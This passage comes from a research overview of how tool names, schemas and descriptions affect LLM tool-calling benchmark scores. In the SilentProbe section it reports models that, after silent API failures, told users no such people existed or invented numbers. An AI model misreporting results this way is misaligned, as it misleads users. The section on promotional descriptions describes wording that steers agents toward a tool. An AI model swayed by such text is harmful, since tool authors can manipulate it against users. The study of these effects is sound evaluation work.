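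They therefore ran a direct test on a smaller model from the same family, xLAM-1B-fc. They masked the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, replacing them with random strings, and left the descriptions intact. If they had done this to the payment tool, the correct call might be:

```json
{"name": "qx7lm", "arguments": {"a9f": "rcp_1042", "k2t": 40, "zz4": "EUR"}}
```

A model can still tell what each field is for from its description, but xLAM-1B-fc's score dropped sharply, so it had relied heavily on the names.

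In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model trained on data where `timeout` was a whole number of seconds may keep writing a number even when a new tool's description specifies text such as "10s".

Their remedy is to mask names during training:

1. They replace the function and parameter names in each training example with random strings.
2. They randomise the default values and add them to the parameter descriptions.
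3. They make the same replacements in the correct answer, so that it still matches the definition.

The names now carry no information, so the model can only learn to make correct calls by using the descriptions. The performance of the resulting Hammer models dropped much less than that of xLAM-1B-fc when names in the test were masked.

Masked training also helped on some benchmarks that kept their original names. Lin and colleagues trained a version of Hammer from DeepSeek-Coder, using the same model family and main dataset as xLAM-7B-fc. For choosing the function and filling in the arguments, this version scored 83.4 on Nexus Raven, compared with 57.5 for xLAM-7B-fc, and 93.2 on Seal-Tools, compared with 76.9. It scored lower than xLAM-7B-fc on both levels of API-Bank, with 75.2 compared with 80.7 on the first and 60.0 compared with 64.2 on the second. The large gains were on the benchmarks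 where xLAM-7B-fc had come last.

Masking may not explain all of Hammer's improvement, because its training data also included 7,500 extra examples in which no tool fits. In a separate trial that better isolates the effect of masking, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Seal-Tools and varied the share of masked examples. With more masking, the model learned Seal-Tools more slowly but did better on API-Bank, which it had not trained on.

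### Renaming tools to suit the model

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the names. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, do this with a method called PA-Tool:

1. The model reads the description of a tool or parameter and proposes 32 names for it.
2. For each proposal, the software counts how many of the others have nearly the same spelling. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest proposal.
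3. The software picks the name with the most near matches, on the theory that a name the model keeps returning to resembles what it saw in training.

For example, `DietTool` became `diet_insights`. With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of the 105 single-turn cases in the RoTBench benchmark, up from 58.1%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, it invented plausible but non-existent tools 80% less often. The gains were smaller on whole tasks, and its score on the shop tasks in τ-bench rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models generally gained less from renaming, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with the new names on RoTBench's single-turn cases.

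It's hard to tell whether the new names helped because they were familiar or because they were clearer. PA-Tool renamed `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`, for example. Human reviewers preferred the new names in about half of their responses and the old ones in a tenth. When two annotators with software experience renamed MetaTool's tools by hand, Llama 3.1 8B scored within 3 points of its results with PA-Tool's names on all four groups of tasks. For this model, much of the benefit probably came from names that describe the tool well, which would also help a human reader.

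RoTBench also includes versions with damaged names and intact descriptions. Lee and colleagues report how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in each:

| Names in the definitions | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% |
| Misspelt | 37.1% |
| Reversed or random characters | 31.9% |
| Swapped between tools | 48.6% |

The model did better with swapped names than with meaningless ones. It must have made some use of the descriptions, because a model that went by names alone should have done worst when each name pointed to the wrong tool. Lee and colleagues conclude that a plausible name helps even when it belongs to another tool.

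Meaningless names may also be harder to copy exactly. Small models often get the form of the answer wrong even with normal names. When Lee and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-7B to write one of the permitted tool names, its score on the original RoTBench cases rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. A drop in score when names are masked can therefore come from copying errors as well as from a failure to understand the description.

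### Do newer models still depend on tool names?

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models after replacing the function names with opaque identifiers but keeping the descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 54% to 27%. No other model's rate changed by more than 3 percentage points. When the researchers kept the names and removed the descriptions, no model's rate changed by more than 4 points. In these tasks, either the name or the description was usually enough to identify the tool.

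*Live API-Bench* found a greater dependence on names in 2025. Replacing each function name with "func" and a number lowered performance slightly on one of its datasets but caused severe failures on the other two. The tests used different models and tools, so newer models may depend less on names, or the tools tested by Liu and colleagues may have had more informative descriptions.

Some models also keep using a familiar call format when a tool requires a different one. Liu and colleagues merged all the functions of a domain into one tool, which takes the name of the desired operation as an argument. Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate fell from 77% to 7%, mainly because it kept calling the operations as if they were still separate tools. When the researchers' program accepted those calls anyway, the rate rose by 69 points, which shows that the model was usually choosing the right operations but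 calling them in the wrong format. The newer Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points from the same change.

### How parameter names affect the choice of tool

A model sees a tool's parameters before deciding whether to use the tool. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), Li, Qiao and Gao tested whether the parameters influence that decision. Among 367,174 tools from MCP registries, they found 169 distinct entries named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters.

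They compared tools for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on GitHub. For each task, they wrote versions of a tool that differed in exactly one of these: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. Five models received 50 requests per task, with two, three or five versions to choose from. In most comparisons, every version could do the job.

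Models often prefer whichever tool comes first in the list, so the researchers varied the order and separated its effect from that of the wording. Their model gives the probability of choosing tool i as

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common or more complete version of the item under test, and 0 otherwise. γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position, and β is the effect of the wording. The odds of choosing a tool with xᵢ = 1 are exp(β) times the odds of choosing one with xᵢ = 0 in the same position.

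When there were three tools to choose from, parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Among the statistically clear results, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names, or odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1. Tool names rarely had a clear effect. This ranking depends on the edits the researchers chose. For example, they compared `send_email` with `send_gmail`, and a less informative tool name would probably have had a larger effect.

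They then gave the models two email tools that were the same except for the name of one parameter. The table shows how often the models chose the tool with the changed name, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Change to one tool | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1% to 10% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35% to 51% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 46% to 55% |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id`, and matching fields in both tools have the same description | 40% to 50% |

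The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because the name suggests an identifier, while the requests gave email addresses. This was sensible when the field had no description, since a field with the same name in `send_payment` does take an identifier, such as rcp_1042. The models weren't just looking for words from the request, because "receiver" never appeared in the requests either. When both tools had the same field descriptions, the name made little difference, so the models do use a field's description when there is one.

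A misleading parameter name can also lead a model to choose the wrong tool. In another test, only one of the two tools had an optional `cc` field. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When that tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53% to 67% of cases, and otherwise chose the tool that couldn't send a copy.

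The wording of the request also affects which parameters models prefer. For the pull request task, one version of the tool had separate `owner` and `repo` fields, and the other combined them in a single `repository` field. All five models preferred separate fields when the request gave the owner and the repository separately. When the request gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, this preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus preferred the single field.

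The schema therefore affects which tool a model chooses as well as how it fills in the arguments. A benchmark may record that a model picked the wrong tool when the cause was the name of one parameter, so separate scores for choosing tools and filling in arguments don't fully separate the two abilities. The order of the tools can also affect the choice. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their server or tool names, all five models chose the one listed first in at least 92% of cases.

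Li, Qiao and Gao used single English requests written by a language model, and they never ran the tools. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so models might be less sensitive to names when they reason before calling a tool.

### What a type adds

The fields `to`, `recipient_id` and `receiver` all had the type string, so the type can't explain the models' preferences. A string may be an address, an identifier or a date. The type mainly rules out malformed calls. Where constrained decoding already does that, a perfect score for types reflects the decoding software more than the model.

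The declared type can also be wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found schemas in StableToolBench that had incorrect types, left out required parameters or included parameters that the service doesn't support. A model that follows such a schema may write a call that the real service would reject, while a model that remembers the service from its training data might ignore the schema and succeed. A live test would then reward remembering the service over reading the schema. Structural matching has the same problem when the reference answers break the schema.

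An enum gives the model more information than a basic type does, but most real parameters don't have one. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 7.5% had an enum, and only 15.2% had any machine-checkable limit beyond the basic type, such as a number range or a text pattern. About 29% had no description.

### Silent failure

In a silent failure, a service accepts a call with a wrong value, ignores or misinterprets part of it, and returns a normal-looking answer instead of an error. *SilentProbe* gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by their job. All four of these calls reported success:

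| `seniority` | `employees_range` | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service supports `vp` but not `vice_president`, so the second call seems to show that no company of this size has a vice president. In the third call, the range has a hyphen where the service requires a comma. The result is the same as without a range, so the service ignored it. This error is harder to notice because the call returns plenty of people, many of them from companies of the wrong size.

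The researchers sent deliberately altered calls to services from 27 vendors. When only the written description gave the limits on a value, 44 of 61 scored calls failed silently. When the schema gave the limits in a form that a program could check, all 111 calls produced an error. The second result is nearly automatic, because a program rejected 110 of those calls before they reached the vendor.

They also gave 12 models everyday tasks, such as finding people in human resources at US companies. The description of the service's `department` parameter gives "executive" as an example but none of the other 17 or so accepted values. All 88 scored attempts to fill in this parameter failed silently. The models tried reasonable values such as `human_resources`, but the service accepts only `hr` for that department. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, only 9 of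 178 attempts failed silently.

Putting the accepted values for `department` in an enum reduced the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The enum gave the models values they had never seen, and full lists written in prose worked nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that models understand an enum much better than prose. An enum also lets a program reject any other value and list the valid ones in its error message.

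Avoiding a silent failure doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Some tasks asked for engineers, but the accepted values the researchers found include `it`, `design` and `research`, not engineering. A model limited to these values will find people, but perhaps not the right ones. The researchers saw a similar problem with a car search whose description offered only "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts, which gives the user a plausible list that doesn't answer the question. The service also accepts the value `cpo`, but the description doesn't mention it.

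In tests of the whole exchange, 94 runs ended with an empty result because of a wrong value. The models tried another value in 11 of these runs but never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no such people existed, in one case saying that no one works in engineering at US companies. In 12%, they made up a number.

Benchmarks whose simulated tools follow the documentation would miss this problem. But the 88 failures all involve one parameter of one service, so they show that the problem affects many models, but not how common it is across services. The researchers are also affiliated with the company that runs Monid, the platform they used to reach the services, and Monid's checks are part of the reason enums look effective.

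### Are familiar names a confound or part of the skill?

One view is that familiar names distort the score. Many benchmarks draw on public catalogues, and a model's training data probably included their naming conventions. If the model fills in `amount` because that name was common in training, its score will overstate how well it can use a company's in-house tools, which may have names like `transfer_v2` and `amt`. The drop in xLAM-1B-fc's score when names are masked supports this view, at least for small models from 2024.

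On the other view, following conventions is part of a deployed model's job, because real documentation is incomplete. *SilentProbe* includes a service with a `language` parameter whose documentation doesn't list the accepted values. The service returns nothing for full language names, but every model wrote `en`, `es` or `fr` without being told, because these codes are an international standard.

Which view is right depends on what the definition contains. If the definition leaves something open, convention is often the best evidence available, and a model that uses it well is more useful. If the definition gives the unit or the format, a model that follows convention instead is making a mistake. The recent models tested by Li, Qiao and Gao seem to make this distinction for at least one field, since a description largely removed their tendency to avoid `recipient_id`. An ordinary benchmark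 item can't test whether a model makes the distinction, because the conventional meaning of the name usually agrees with the description.

Scores with original and masked names would be more informative together than either alone:

| Original names | Masked names | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can work from the descriptions |
| High | Low | The model relies on names, or the descriptions lack something that the names conveyed |
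| Low | High | The original names mislead the model |
| Low | Low | The difficulty lies elsewhere, for example in the requests or the documentation |

Suppose two models score 85% with the original names, but with masked names one scores 83% and the other 55%. Either might suit a developer whose tools follow common conventions. The model that scores 83% is the safer choice for in-house tools with odd names and good descriptions. If those tools have no descriptions, neither score is much help.

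A low masked score is only meaningful if the descriptions are complete. Masking `rcp`, `amt` and `cur` in a tool described only as "Makes a transfer" would leave three anonymous fields, and no model could identify which one takes the amount. Random strings also add the copying problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) avoids it by using ordinary words that don't repeat the original ones, so `currency_conversion.get_rate` becomes `fx_historical_lookup`. It changes tool names, parameter names and descriptions separately and then together, so evaluators can see which change lowers the score. But a new name can introduce a false hint. "Historical" might make a model less likely to use the tool for today's rate, much as `recipient_id` made models less likely to enter an email address.

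Masking also can't show what a model does when a familiar name and the description disagree. To test this, a benchmark could keep the name `amount` and change its description to "Amount in cents". If the user asks to send 40 euros, a model that uses the description will write 4000, and one that relies on the name's usual meaning will write 40, which sends 40 cents.

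## How much does the wording of a tool's description change the result?

Changing the unit of `amount` to cents is a fair test because the description gives the unit. Many real descriptions leave out such details. If a tool's only description is "Makes a transfer", the model has to guess the unit, and a correct call may be luck. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the documentation it received.

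Suppose two models attempt the same 100 banking tasks twice, first with one-line descriptions and then with detailed ones. The figures in this table are invented:

| Tasks completed (invented) | One-line descriptions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 |
| Model B | 61 | 83 |

Suppose model A accurately infers what a terse description leaves out, so it gains little from added detail, while model B infers poorly but follows written instructions closely. A would rank first on a leaderboard that used one-line descriptions, but B would overtake it if the descriptions were detailed. Both rankings would be correct, since A would suit a company with poorly documented tools and B would suit one willing to document its tools properly.

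Whether this happens in practice depends on how poor real descriptions are and on whether better ones help some models more than others.

### What real descriptions are like

Two studies from February 2026 examined the descriptions on MCP servers. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 856 tools from 103 servers. They identified six description components from Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, and had three language models score every description on each component from 1 to 5. An average below 3 counted as a defect.

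| Component | What it should provide | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and returns | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Known restrictions and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each parameter means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
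| Examples | At least one example of correct use | 77.9% |

In total, 97.1% of the tool descriptions had at least one defect. PayPal's tool for creating invoices, for instance, has the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Servers from companies and other official bodies did not score significantly better than those from volunteers.

The 97.1% figure overstates the problem, because a tool counts as defective even if it lacks only an example, and Hasan and colleagues later found that leaving out examples made no significant difference to agents' success. The 56% with an unclear purpose is more worrying, since a model needs to know what a tool does before it can choose it. But that figure depends on the cutoff, and a search tool for Airbnb fell just below it with scores of 3, 2 and 3.

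A description can also be clear and complete but wrong. To look for such errors, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with the code behind the tools on 10,831 servers. They looked for 18 kinds of defect, which they grouped under four qualities:

- accuracy, meaning that the description matches the code
- functionality, meaning that it is clear what the tool does and when to use it
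- completeness, which covers parameters, return values and side effects
- conciseness

The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also use. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it omitted what the tool returns. The description omitted when to use the tool in 2,972 cases and included irrelevant detail in 2,904. These counts are approximate because a small model, GPT-4o mini, identified the defects without running the tools.

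Wrong meanings are especially awkward for a benchmark because, like wrong types in a schema, they count against a model that follows the documentation.

### What happened when researchers expanded the descriptions

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions help agents. They expanded the descriptions in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each description to fill in what was missing, apart from the examples.
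2. The researchers ran each tool on at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail, and recorded the results.
3. GPT-4.1 mini used these records to add realistic examples and limitations.

They then ran MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, with the new descriptions:

| Model | Tasks completed, original → expanded | Average steps per task, original → expanded |
|---|---|---|
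| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. More steps raise the cost, and so do longer descriptions, because the program sends the descriptions to the model again at each step. Success rates rose most in finance, where all four models gained at least 15 points.

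Hasan and colleagues tested only Qwen3-Next under the same conditions with both sets of descriptions. For the other three models, they took the results with the original descriptions from the benchmark's own publication. Qwen3-Next's success rate rose by a statistically significant amount, which supports the claim that better descriptions help. The evidence on whether they require more steps is less clear, because Qwen3-Next's average number of steps fell. To save space, it received shorter descriptions than the other models, without examples or parameter explanations. Hasan and colleagues also report that about three quarters of its tasks took more steps than before, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average.

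Success fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and domain. Three involved Qwen3-Coder, and judging by the percentages, each fell by a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 succeeded on 10 of 55 web searches, down from 15, but the researchers had switched to a different search server because the original one limited free queries. These four cases are weak evidence that a longer description can reduce success.

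A follow-up experiment with only parts of the expanded descriptions gives a better reason to think so. GPT-4.1 completed 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full descriptions but 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines for a share-price lookup tool included a useful instruction to set the end date one day later than expected. The limitations included a vague remark about an unresolved contradiction, which may have confused the model. On navigation tasks, however, the same model did best with the full descriptions, completing 31% of tasks, compared with 20% with only the purpose and guidelines.

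The results may also include a real case of the ranking flip. GLM-4.5 was 6.5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 with the original descriptions and about 4 points behind with the expanded ones. But GLM-4.5 could not run the tasks on managing code repositories with the expanded descriptions, and its overall score doesn't match its results by domain. A fairer comparison leaves out those tasks and the web searches for both models. Of the remaining 143 tasks, GLM-4.5 completed 39 and GPT-4.1 completed 34 with the original descriptions. With the expanded ones, they completed 46 and 53. The order still changes, but leads of five and seven tasks could be due to chance.

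### Descriptions that work like advertisements

Some additions to a tool's description make a model use the tool more without telling it anything useful. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a copy of the tool to 258 BFCL items that offer only one. The two tools had the same function and parameters, and their names differed only in a final 1 or 2. The researchers then edited one tool's description and ran each item with the tools in both orders to cancel out the effect of position.

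The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original. A value of 1.0 means no preference:

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the tool is the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Names Google as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
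| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claims that over 100,000 users trust the tool | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| More professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Adds a translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Several of these changes together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

In a larger test, all ten models favoured a tool whose description claimed it was the most effective. On average, they correctly used this tool in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most susceptible, with 87.2% for the edited tool and 0.0% for the original. It also preferred a tool described as "Trusted by OpenAI", by 76.0% to 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, though one model isn't enough to establish this. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less susceptible.

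These edits hardly affected accuracy. GPT-4.1 made a correct call with at least one of the tools in 78% to 81% of cases, whichever edit the researchers used. An ordinary BFCL item with one suitable tool would therefore not show the effect. The effect would matter more on a benchmark with many similar tools, especially if only one of them counts as correct.

A tool's description can help the model judge whether the tool fits the request, for example by stating that a transfer is immediate and final. A claim that the tool is the best of its kind doesn't help, because any developer can make it. Active maintenance might be a good reason to prefer a tool, but the models in the experiment couldn't check whether a tool was actually maintained. When several tools compete, a model's choices therefore reflect how persuasive the descriptions are as well as how well the tools fit.

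The same problem affects experiments with honest improvements. Wang and colleagues formed ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of the requests. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but a fairer baseline would be how often the model chose that server before the rewrite.

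A separate test varied one quality of the description at a time. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the share of requests for which the model chose the tool from 6.2% to 17.8%. Making the description accurate raised the share from 7.1% to 15.9%. The model never saw the code, so it couldn't have checked which descriptions were accurate. It may have chosen tools with accurate descriptions more often because those descriptions were more specific. If so, a specific but false description might have done equally well.

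A benchmark could test whether a model chooses a tool for its function or for its promotional wording by adding the same claim to a distractor, a tool that doesn't fit the task. For example, `request_payment` is the wrong tool for a user who wants to send 40 euros, even if its description claims that it is the most effective payment tool. If a model switches to `request_payment` when that claim is added, the wording has influenced its choice.

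### Does one style of documentation suit every model?

If the same additions to tool descriptions helped every model, benchmark builders could agree on a standard format. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such additions. It first compared the documentation in 14 tool collections, including API-Bank and τ-bench, and identified 17 kinds of information, or fields. All 14 give a tool's name and what it does, but only two give advice on using the tool, and only two state the conditions for calling it.

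They then took 26 tools for simulated office work and changed one field at a time, removing it if it was present and adding it if it was missing. On average, a single change raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues present detailed results for three domains, which are data analysis, email management and calendar management. Only six of the 17 fields affected success in the same direction in all three. Adding the conditions for calling a tool always raised the success rate. Removing the tool's name, its task domain, the type of its return values, the template for its replies or the label for optional parameters always lowered it. The other fields had mixed effects. For example, labelling the required parameters raised GPT-4o's success rate by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.6 points in email management.

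The effects also varied between models. Removing the label for optional parameters made GPT-4o and GLM-5 less successful at data analysis, but improved Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points. The direction of the effect was inconsistent across these three models for 12 of the 17 fields.

Chance could explain much of this pattern. If every effect were as random as a coin toss, all three results would agree for a quarter of the fields, or about four out of 17. Lu and colleagues found agreement for six fields across the domains and five across the models. Many of the apparent reversals may therefore be variation between runs. The larger effects, such as the loss of up to 13.75 points when the task domain was missing, are less likely to be chance.

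Lu and colleagues conclude that documentation should be adapted to each agent, and their system, DocsChisel, does this automatically:

1. The agent attempts a set of requests with the original documentation, and the system collects the failed runs.
2. A language model compares each failure with the correct solution and identifies the fields that may have caused it.
3. The model adds, removes or rewrites those fields.
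4. The agent tries again. The new version remains a candidate only if it does at least as well as the original on a separate set of requests.

After up to five rounds, the system picks the best candidate. On requests not used for tuning, success rates were on average 96% higher than with the original documentation. This increase is relative, so a rise from 10% to 20% would count as 100%.

The success rate depended heavily on which model rewrote the documentation. With GPT-4o as the agent on the same data analysis tasks, it was 21.3% when GPT-4o rewrote the documentation, 35.6% when GLM-5 did, and 56.3% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a score can't be attributed to the agent's model alone.

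### Learning to rewrite descriptions

DocsChisel takes nearly 13 minutes per tool and needs requests with known solutions. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* presents a faster method, in which a small model writes a better description from the tool's existing definition alone. Early in training, most examples included records of successful and failed calls. Later, most examples omitted them, so the model had to learn what kinds of information are usually missing. The training used 991 tools, none of which appeared in the tests.

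GPT-4.1 then attempted several benchmarks with the original and the rewritten descriptions:

| Benchmark | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, requests with several steps | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, requests with one step | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| BFCL version 2, experts' requests | 88.6% | 89.0% |
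| BFCL version 2, users' requests | 79.3% | 80.6% |

The wording mattered most when a task had several steps or the model had many tools to choose from. RestBench offers 40 or 54 tools at a time, whereas the BFCL items offer one to three on average. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on BFCL. The three models gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points, and their order stayed the same. For simple requests like these, the wording seems unlikely to change a ranking unless the models have very close scores.

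Much of the improvement doesn't require special training. Prompting a model to follow general advice on writing documentation raised GPT-4.1's success on StableToolBench's multi-step requests to 41.5% and achieved about three quarters of the full gain. On single-step requests, prompting did slightly better than the trained model.

Shortening descriptions had mixed results. EasyTool, an earlier method, condenses documentation into brief instructions in a fixed format. On StableToolBench, GPT-4.1 did worse with these instructions than with the original descriptions, but it did better with them on both parts of RestBench. The researchers attribute the worse result on StableToolBench to EasyTool's prompts, which its developers designed for older models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts helped the same agent on RestBench.

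Rewriting can also introduce errors. The original documentation for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a location is, lists "movie, series, episode" as the possible reply formats, apparently copied from a film database. The trained model corrected this, but it also changed the instructions for the address. The original asks for a URL-encoded address, in which codes replace spaces and other special characters, while the new description forbids this encoding. The model had never called the service, so it had no direct evidence for the change. The researchers acknowledge that their model may invent restrictions, but they did not measure how often it does.

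### When the schema misstates the tool

A better description can't fully compensate for a wrong schema, so before their experiments the researchers repaired the StableToolBench schemas that misstate the real services. An agent called each tool and read the replies. If a reply indicated a missing parameter, for example, the agent added that parameter to the schema and tried again. All the methods in the comparison used the repaired schemas, so the comparison is fair. However, the scores can't be compared directly with earlier StableToolBench results, even on the same tasks, because the models received different tool definitions.

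### Should a benchmark use raw, cleaned or optimised descriptions?

Each choice answers a different question:

| Descriptions | What the score measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, as the tool's developers published them | How well a model copes with the documentation it would meet on public servers | Some failures are the fault of the documentation, and some successes are lucky guesses |
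| Cleaned, with errors corrected and the same text for every model | How well a model uses accurately documented tools | The score is too optimistic for badly documented tools |
| Optimised separately for each model | What a model can achieve after someone has tuned the documentation for it | The score also depends on the tuning method and its budget |

Benchmarks with raw descriptions are best for someone connecting an assistant to public MCP servers, where most descriptions have gaps. Cleaned descriptions suit a company that writes its own tools and can correct the documentation. Many benchmark builders clean their catalogues, but correcting an error is different from adding advice. If `send_payment` takes an amount in cents but its description gives the unit as euros, correcting the description makes the task fair. Adding a hint that users often confuse the two makes the task easier, and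 may help some models more than others.

Optimised descriptions are useful to a company that has already chosen a model and wants the best results from it, but they are harder to use in a ranking. If the benchmark's builders tune the descriptions for one model and give the same text to all the others, that model has an advantage. If they tune them for each model, they need to give every model the same amount of tuning and keep the test requests separate from those used for tuning, as Lu and colleagues did.

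A general leaderboard could report scores with both raw and cleaned descriptions. The difference would show how much each model depends on good documentation. The builders would also have to publish the exact tool definitions with each score, because correcting them later can change the result. The main obstacle is cost. According to Hasan and colleagues, one run of MCP-Universe costs between $75 and $600 per model, and a second set of descriptions would roughly double that.

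## How well does a benchmark score carry over to a different set of tools?

A company that picks a model from a leaderboard usually connects it to tools that weren't in the benchmark. The level of the score carries over if a model that scores 85% on the benchmark also completes about 85% of the company's tasks. The order carries over if the better of two models on the benchmark is also better with the company's tools, and the company only needs the order to choose a model.

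A company that uses the model may have more tools than the benchmark includes, and some of them may resemble each other. Its users may word their requests differently, and its tools may fail. The benchmark's items may be closer to the model's training data than the company's requests are. A real task may also take ten or twenty calls instead of one.

### More tools, and more similar ones

Microsoft's 2025 survey, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, covers 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and an assistant may use several servers at once. The survey found 775 tools with clashing names. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers and `send_message` on 9. OpenAI's software for building agents stops with an error when names clash, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name to tell the tools apart. Other names differ but are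 easy to confuse, such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `websearch`.

Microsoft calls it "tool-space interference" when tools that work well separately make an agent less effective together. For instance, an agent may be able to reach GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. If it switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. The survey counted clashing names but did not measure how often they cause failures.

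Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, measured how success depends on the tools a model sees. They gave seven models simulated tasks with calendars, email, files and contacts, and a registry of 25, 100 or 250 tools. They enlarged the registry with distractors, including near-duplicates of the right tool, tools that accept the same arguments but do something else, and risky tools that delete or share things. Before each step, one of six filters decided which tools the model could see. These are the results for the main test, which mixed all kinds of distractor:

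| Tools the model could see | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 125 | 32.1% |
| The five that shared the most words with the task | 4.8 | 22.1% |
| The ten that shared the most words with the task | 9.5 | 22.4% |
| Those whose requirements were already met | 26 | 24.0% |
| Those that might be needed at some point | 26 | 24.0% |
| Only those needed for the next step | 1 | 85.7% |

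The 32.1% suggests that a high score with a few tools is a poor predictor of performance with a hundred. But the number of tools can't be the whole explanation. The models did worse with 26 tools than with 125, even though the filter that kept every usable tool should always have kept the right one.

The filter left models about one tool to choose from, so the 85.7% doesn't measure how well they choose. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2% of the tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of them, so something other than the choice of tool must have caused most of Sonnet's failures. The filter also relied on a specification of what each tool requires and changes, which most real catalogues lack.

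Babu and Iyer also tested each kind of distractor separately, but they report only the best filter's results, such as 90.6% with near-duplicates and 88.4% with risky tools. These figures are weak evidence of how models would perform if they could see the near-duplicates.

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, varied the number of tools separately from their similarity. Their software, FuncBenchGen, generates functions with random names such as `func_yep`. The model receives some starting values and must work out which functions to call, and in what order, to find a target value. Some of the distractors, which are functions the model doesn't need, accept a value that a necessary function returns, so they look like a plausible next step. The other distractors have no connection to the necessary functions.

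Most models scored lowest when the distractors looked plausible. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with unrelated distractors than with none. A catalogue with a hundred unrelated tools may therefore be easier to use than one with ten tools that all take a customer number.

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) reports a smaller effect from adding similar tools to 200 BFCL items. The average number of tools per item rose from 2.7 to 5.6, and the accuracy of nine models fell by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points. In one item, a user asks for Manchester United's rank in the Premier League. With the added tools, a model requested the whole league table instead of the team's position. A user could still find the answer there, so some of these errors would not matter in practice.

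### Different wording and unreliable tools

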